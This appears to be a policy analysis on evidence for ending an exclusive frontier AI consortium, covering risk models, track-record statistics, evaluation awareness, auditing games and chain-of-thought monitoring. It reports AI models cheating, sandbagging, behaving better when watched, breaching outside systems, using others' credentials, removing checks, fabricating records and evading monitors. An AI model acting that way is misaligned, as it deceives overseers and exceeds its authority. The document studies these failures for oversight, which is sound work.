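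Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so the best policy is to start with the least risky sectors and expand gradually.

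Their example assumes a 20% probability that a disaster will occur, on average 20 years after the start if one does, and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The slow pace makes sense because a year without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety. Under their formula, the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to only about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

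The two most important assumptions are that some sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the new one. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn from early use, which would favour experiments. A full monopoly would rule out such experiments with outside developers.

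The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That is a reasonable argument for opening development when society would survive the possible harms and a company could pay for them. It does not apply to a catastrophe after which no court would remain to enforce liability.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) dispute that halting technological progress is safe. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. Stopping at any level makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a small yearly risk adds up. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, which improves the chance of survival if safer levels lie ahead.

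Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why the future might be safer. Richer societies have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

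This is a good argument against an indefinite halt, but a consortium that keeps working has not halted. The result also assumes that society can turn its growing wish for safety into policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this, and admitting competing developers might make coordination harder. The main result does not cover risks from developing a technology, as opposed to having it. If each new system carries its own risk of disaster, building the same systems faster does not change the chance of eventual disaster, but stopping before the dangerous ones would reduce it.

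### How drug regulators choose between errors

Drug regulators face a similar choice, since they can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. By convention, they often limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat derive error rates that vary with the disease's severity. When a disease is deadly and has no good treatment, rejecting a useful drug does great harm, so it is worth tolerating more false approvals. Regulators can be stricter about drugs for milder diseases.

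Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. On that view, a long delay is fatal, so the standard of proof should be fairly low. But a stable patient whose current treatment works should ask for much better evidence before surgery. Governments could likewise set a lower standard for ending the monopoly if it was close to collapse, and a higher one if it was safe, well governed and sharing what it made.

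The probability that a particular drug approval is wrong depends on both the trial's error rate and how likely the drug was to work before the trial. The same is true of alignment tests. The next table shows the largest share of flawed methods that a test could clear if one clean result is to justify opening. It uses H/B ratios of 100 and 1,000, a specificity of 80% and no loss from delay.

| Probability of a flaw before the test | H/B = 100 | H/B = 1,000 |
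|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

A 2.5% error rate would be strict enough in only one of these four cases. Drug regulators can also measure their error rate by testing drugs against placebos, and can withdraw a harmful drug later. Nobody can repeatedly release flawed superintelligent systems to measure how often the test misses them.

### Future generations and disputed probabilities

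Much of the disagreement about the threshold comes from disagreement about whose losses count. In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also says his results do not by themselves imply particular policies. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

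If governments count future generations equally, H includes everyone who would never be born after an extinction. H then becomes enormous relative to B, and the threshold approaches zero. The threshold applies only to the risk that opening adds, so a threshold near zero doesn't necessarily justify keeping the monopoly forever. Governments would open development as soon as doing so no longer increased the total risk of existential catastrophe, and immediately if the monopoly were the more dangerous option.

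Jones finds that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too. However, 91% is the risk worth accepting when the alternative is never having the technology. A government that waited ten years for better evidence would lose only ten years of those benefits, so the figure is no reason to hurry. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for future generations if they make extinction less likely.

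People alive today would not agree on a threshold either. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives would. Developers may also accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than the few percent that might be rational for humanity. Once development is no longer exclusive, each developer would apply its own threshold.

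Another dispute is whether anyone can put a number on q. Jones calls his yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". In his simpler model, with gamma at 1, a 1% risk justifies using AI for 40 years, at a total risk of one in three, while a 2% risk means stopping immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that the values in their model are hugely uncertain. If experts cannot tell 1% from 2%, a rule that depends on telling 0.1% from 1% looks hard to apply.

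One response is to avoid probabilities and require specific achievements, such as a successful trial with outside developers. That would be easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide that those achievements are enough, which means judging the remaining risk. Another is to use a range of estimates and end exclusive development only when the highest credible estimate is below the threshold. This protects against overconfidence, but it gives a veto to the most pessimistic expert whom governments consider credible.

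Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem. If three experts put the added risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 10%, the average is 3.5%, which is too high to justify opening at H/B = 100, but the middle estimate of 0.5% is below the one-shot threshold. Even if new evidence convinced the two more optimistic experts that the risk was zero, the average would fall only to 3.3%. Governments should therefore agree on how to combine conflicting estimates before they receive them. Otherwise, each could choose the method that gives the answer it already wanted.

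## Track records and behavioural tests

Governments would have less to argue about if someone could measure the risk instead of estimating it. The obvious way to measure it is to run AI systems and count how often they fail. A track record is a deployed system's history of failures and failure-free operation, and simple statistics limit what even a failure-free record can prove.

### The rule of three

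Suppose a system fails at each task with probability p, and the result of one task doesn't affect another. It then completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

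p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and showing less than one failure in a million takes about 3 million. If one task fails, the required totals rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million.

Three million tasks is not many for a popular AI system. But a system that handled a billion tasks a day and failed once in a million would fail a thousand times a day. That would be acceptable if the failures were wrong answers, but not if they were escapes from human control.

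For catastrophes, a more useful unit is the developer-year, meaning one year of one developer's work. In the earlier example, a 1% limit over ten years allowed each of twenty developers a risk of about 0.005% a year. Proving from track records alone that developers met this limit would take 60,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with all twenty working. Ten years without a catastrophe at a single consortium would show only that its yearly risk was below about 26%.

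The rule also holds only if overseers notice every failure. If they catch one in ten, they need ten times as many clean tasks to support the same claim.

### Aircraft, cars and the limits of testing

Safety engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to confirm such a figure. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is t/(t + s). The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

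In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command-and-control system in which the estimated time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A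 repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

Driverless cars pose the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support each of three claims about deaths, and how long that would take a fleet of 100 driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

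| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are no deadlier than human drivers (if nobody dies in the test) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The estimated death rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The cars are 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row again applies the rule of three. Common failures are much easier to measure, and the same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes with about a month of crash-free driving. A track record can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about small failures but very little about rare, severe ones. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

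Some people think testing can provide stronger evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, when developers of driverless cars always take many precautions and testing adds to the confidence these provide. The contributor still finds strong claims hard to prove, because the confidence justified after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence justified before it.

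The same reasoning applies to a consortium. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that its method has a flaw that causes a catastrophe in one year out of ten, and assume that a sound method never causes one. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the 10% to about 3.7%. If the flaw would cause a catastrophe only once a century, those ten years would lower it to just 9.1%. If the flaw would appear only in more capable models, those ten years would not lower it at all.

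Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways to handle the problem. One is to certify software by good practice without putting a number on its reliability, as aviation authorities did, but Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. The other is to design the wider system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry didn't allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is another reason to have separate backup systems. A government could require AI developers to have such backups too, but it would then need evidence about the backups at every developer allowed in when exclusive development ended.

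### Why AI is a harder case

A developer could finish Butler and Finelli's test in little more than a year by running a million copies of a model at once. But the copies have identical weights, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. If a developer runs 3 million tasks that are variations on 3,000 situations, and the model does the same thing in every variation of a situation, a record without failures provides only as much evidence as 3,000 tasks would. A flaw that shows only when a model has a real chance to escape could go undetected through any number of tasks that don't offer one.

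Developers also replace their best models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini accept evidence from an old product for a new one only if the two are very similar, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The lack of such a measure matters even more for a consortium, because its exit claim would cover models more capable than any it had run.

A program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Ending exclusive development would change the environment, so a record from the consortium's secure facility might not hold for competing companies and their customers.

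Finally, engineers learn from accidents. Pilot studies suit driverless cars because a bad pilot study kills a few people and the authorities can then stop it. But some AI failures, such as a permanent loss of human control, would leave nobody able to learn from them. Before such a failure, the record contains no example of one, though the danger may be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the lack of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the rise in risk as models become more capable.

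### Tests that a model can recognise

A behavioural test puts a model in a chosen situation, such as a chance to cheat, and records what it does. Testers can create situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, so they can learn in a week what might otherwise take years to show up.

Behavioural tests still cannot reproduce the hardest situations. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that most tests of dangerous capabilities are much easier than the feared act. He proposes adding "limit evals", which would be about as hard as the act itself, such as walking an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Easy tests of ability can still reassure, because a model that fails them would almost certainly fail a hard one. Easy tests of alignment don't give the same reassurance, because a model that behaves well when little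 is at stake may still misbehave when it could gain a great deal. No responsible tester can check this by offering the model a real opportunity to seize power.

Testers therefore use simulations, but models increasingly detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in the internal states of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

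A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions against their instructions. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated. Experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the two organisations couldn't rule out that part of the improvement would disappear in real use.

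Later results are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's statements that it is in a test have little effect on its behaviour. But Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

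The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real cases from OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

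The models' success rate depended most on their guess about the test's purpose. It was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models is a small sample. But the study shows that evaluation awareness can mislead governments in either direction. They could end exclusivity too early if a model behaves better in tests than in real use, or keep it too long if the model behaves worse.

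In the more dangerous case, a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, so passing that test is no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. If a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 83.7% of them, about 490 remain usable. By the rule of three, that is enough to show a failure rate below about 0.6%, but not below 0.1%. The number of usable tests could be smaller still, because models don't always mention that they have recognised a test.

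### The system cards of 2026

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put that awareness into words. Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, while its internal states indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties in that model and repeats the company's view that the more capable Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk".

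By November the measured awareness had grown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic measured the share of test transcripts in which the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, and found 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious omission, because without that estimate nobody can correct the test results for awareness.

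*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small test by an outsider, in which Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work on a single change of wording.

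Test results also differ greatly between developers. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on how often models get around the rules to score higher without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used only 25 scenarios, and even a perfect result in 25 independent scenarios would show only that a model breaks the rules in fewer than about 11% of such cases. Still, a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that one developer's good results are weak evidence of what others would build if exclusive development ended.

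Developers can make tests more realistic, but the improvement may not last. OpenAI says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if it is built from real conversations, because the models detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies. A treaty that named a particular test as its exit criterion could therefore be relying on one that newer models can recognise. Behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model is aligned, though examining its internals may help. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A consortium should accept that as a possible outcome of a test and keep the monopoly until someone can make the assessment.

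### When agents reached outside systems

Real failures do not have this problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorization. Several of these intrusions happened during security tests that should have kept the agents away from real targets. In one case, the victim announced the attack before the developer traced it to its own agents.

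OpenAI has also found failures in its own models by giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for them. According to Infobae, the audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. In an earlier case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

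Someone who favours opening development could reply that these incidents were mostly human errors, since people had set up the tests badly, and that nobody died and the developers told the public. This is partly right, because better containment would have stopped some of the intrusions. But an aligned agent does what its developers intend even when a barrier fails, so it should stop when it finds itself in a stranger's system. Opening development would also increase the number of people making mistakes in how they set up tests.

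Such a record would rule out any claim that these models can be trusted to stay within their authority, and the same would be true for a consortium whose models had a similar record. The consortium would have to explain what caused each incident and show that later models, trained with the same method, no longer behave this way when the barrier is missing. Because one attack was traced to its source only after a delay, governments should also ask how quickly the consortium would detect an incident before they give it credit for having none.

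### Incident counts as an exit criterion

Finke's objection, that a lack of incidents under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, is particularly strong for a monopoly. The consortium would restrict who could use its models and what the models could do, so incidents could disappear even if alignment had not improved. A government might still propose a simple rule, such as opening development after five years without a serious incident, because it would be easy to understand and would reward the consortium for preventing harm.

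A raw count of incidents also mixes different problems. Finke cites a tally of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 (57%) were attributed to malicious actors. Better policing could lower the total without making any model more aligned, and wider use could raise it even if each model became safer. It is often unclear whether the system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible.

A better criterion would be the rate of failures per task, including near misses, with alignment failures counted separately from misuse. If failures stayed equally rare as the consortium gave its models more users, more freedom and less supervision, that would be some evidence about what would happen after opening. Minor failures would be common enough to measure, as crashes are for driverless cars. But someone would still have to argue that whatever prevents the minor failures also prevents catastrophic ones.

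A serious unexplained incident should delay opening frontier AI development to others, because it is direct evidence that something is wrong, but several years without one should not be enough to justify ending the monopoly.

### Predicting and fixing failures

A field can also build a record of predicting failures correctly. Before training a new model, researchers would write down which failures they expected, how often each would occur and which changes to training would remove them. Outsiders would then compare the predictions with the results. This would be a stricter version of the record of solved problems that Scher and colleagues want before the halt they propose ends.

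A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a method is sound, because a method with a rare hidden flaw can produce one too. Ten quiet years are only about 1.1 times as likely under a sound method as under one that causes a catastrophe once a century. Testing researchers' predictions can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers who understood their models would get 90% of difficult predictions right, and researchers who didn't would get 50%. Ten correct predictions out of ten would then be about 360 times as likely if the researchers understood their models. Eight out of ten would be only about four times as likely, so the consortium must not be able to leave out its misses. Easy predictions would prove little, since researchers who didn't understand their models could also get them right.

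Littlewood and Strigini report that no single model of how software reliability grows is accurate for every program. Engineers therefore compare the past predictions of many models with what happened, and learn which ones to trust for the program they are testing. The same approach could apply to AI, where the most valuable predictions would be those made from one generation about a more capable one, because ending exclusive development depends on that kind of extrapolation.

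The field does not yet have such a record. Hsu and Arnesen found a gap opposite to the one people usually fear. The post on Fable 5.2 appeared four days after its author had published evidence that models often keep cheating when they are obviously in a test, and Fable 5.2 was already an exception. Fixes are also lagging, since Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness has risen with each of the four models in the comparison.

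Even a perfect record would not be enough without other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten aligned generations in a row would give 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 generations, or nearly a century at one a year. A consortium that wanted to end exclusive development sooner would need some other reason to expect success, such as a well-tested explanation of why its method works.

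## Interpretability and formal proof

Such an explanation might be found inside the model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can do as well on those tests as an aligned model. Until it misbehaves, the two differ only in what they compute. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal states to work out what it computes.

Internal evidence would matter less if researchers could predict from theory how training carries over to new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of this and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks the ability to test alignment techniques by experiment is, for now, arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

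### How a check of a model's internals would work

A language model processes text in dozens of layers. In each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers would record the activations while the model worked through many texts, including some that gave it a chance to cheat or deceive.

They would then extract features, the meaningful parts of those lists. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary that it has learned:

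x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is a pattern, each f is its strength (usually zero), and e is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If e is only 1% of the total, it may be noise, or it may contain something the model uses only when it has a real chance to escape. The dictionary is also least likely to learn the rarest patterns, because learning them does little to reduce its training error.

Researchers link a feature to a concept by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and often have another AI model suggest the label. But a feature labelled "deception" may respond to stories about liars and not to the model's own lies.

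Researchers can test a feature's label by strengthening or removing the feature while the model is running and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the intervention may push the model into a state it would never enter by itself. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, steered models towards honesty in this way and found that the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. Removing a feature can also mislead, because the model may have another way of producing the same behaviour.

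Finally, researchers would search for signs of deception or hidden aims. They might use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from honest and dishonest answers. Researchers staged most of the available examples of dishonesty, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may represent dishonesty differently.

An interpretability check is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers find a feature for hiding things from testers, and removing it changes what the model does, governments have a strong reason to keep the monopoly. If they find nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or the aim may be in a part of the model the feature dictionary missed, in a mislabelled feature, or in a form absent from the probe's training data. Governments would need to know how often a check misses a real flaw, which researchers usually measure by planting flaws in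 models and asking auditors to find them.

### What auditors found

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting faults in how it was graded, and to conceal that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the aim without knowing in advance what to look for. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result is evidence about only one flaw.

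People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to replay it. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

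Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This is good evidence that internal access can help, but it is a problem for a consortium like MAGIC, which would restrict what outsiders can see. Auditors who could only chat with its models would lack that access.

AuditBench covers more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the agent's success rate with ordinary chat and with some of the extra tools.

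| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use to begin its answer | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that examine the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models that had received stronger training against confessing. Part of the problem was how the agent used the results. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions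 about puzzles and missed the cheating.

In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a flaw and a catastrophe 100 times as bad as opening would be good, governments would need a test that clears at most 15% of flawed methods. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42%. It missed only 13.4% of one relatively easy group of models, but a real auditor would have ten guesses without being told which was right.

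By the rule of three, auditors would have to find all of about 20 different planted flaws to show that they miss fewer than 15%. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the audit, they would have to show that they miss fewer than 0.8%, which would require finding all of about 375.

An audit must also recognize when a model is sound. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with five models at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team had trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to hide their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all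 three harmless models as sandbagging.

The blue team then had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. A probe correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but it also responded to harmless quirks such as the double negatives. Training each model on one correct answer to a test question was the most useful technique. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance but sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

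The red team was trying to defeat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues note that flaws arising by accident may be easier to find. The result still matters beyond deception, because a claim that a method works up to capability C depends on knowing how capable the tested models are, and sandbagging would make that estimate too low.

### What internal tools add

An auditor who uses an interpretability tool to find a flaw in a model might have found it just by asking the model. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of asking, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, such as a rule for whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

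When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that trace how strongly the decision depends on each fact improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let I be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most:

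√(I/2)

If the information I is 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. A tool can therefore produce a detailed picture of a model's internals without making the model's behaviour any easier to predict.

All these experiments rely on planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of it, whereas a flaw that emerged in ordinary training might be more spread out. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make interpretability tools look less effective. When they retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Success rates from auditing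 games are therefore at best a rough guide to how often auditors would find a natural flaw.

### Whether interpretability can become a reliable test

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could become a reliable test of alignment, like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that it will not reliably find deception, because the tools make errors and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

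The results so far fit Nanda's view better than Amodei's. They do not refute Amodei's view, because he hopes for future tools and researchers tested current ones. But a government could not end exclusive development based on a scan that does not exist yet.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This tool looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. It measures the average effect of each activation on the model's later output across many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The researchers found that these concepts form a small, privileged part of the model's activity, available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace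 in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people can describe a plan but not how their brains control their posture.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss what the work implies about consciousness. They wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the work's authors, so it is closer to an expert review than to an independent replication.

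For an auditor, whether a model is conscious matters less than whether it can plan a deception without using the part of its activity that the Jacobian lens covers. If it can't, the lens might detect deliberate scheming that the model never writes down. More habitual misbehaviour could still occur in the much larger part that the lens does not cover.

Finke describes how this research could provide a condition for relaxing an AI agreement. Developers would have to build a model above a set level of capability and explain its outputs with a complete list of understandable features. Present tools can't produce a complete list, and there is no agreed way to measure completeness precisely.

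### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for safety but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

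Monitorability is how far an overseer can follow a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures it with 13 evaluations. In some, researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the model used it. In others, they choose problems with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which one the model followed. They also check whether the monitor can predict a measurable outcome, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

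Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor in December 2025, and reading their reasoning worked much better than watching only their actions and answers. OpenAI saw little harm to monitoring from further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though it had studied only two training runs. A later OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treats this difficulty as reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it.

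GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra controlled its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was of medium length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

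These tests mostly show what Astra can do when asked to hide, not that it hides unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in innocent-looking text, so tasks that need long reasoning may still be hard to hide. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

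Reduced monitorability makes that last result harder to interpret. If monitors caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, they would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often. A difference that large is unlikely where monitors can also see a model's actions, but governments would need to know how much misbehaviour the monitors miss before treating fewer flags as evidence of alignment.

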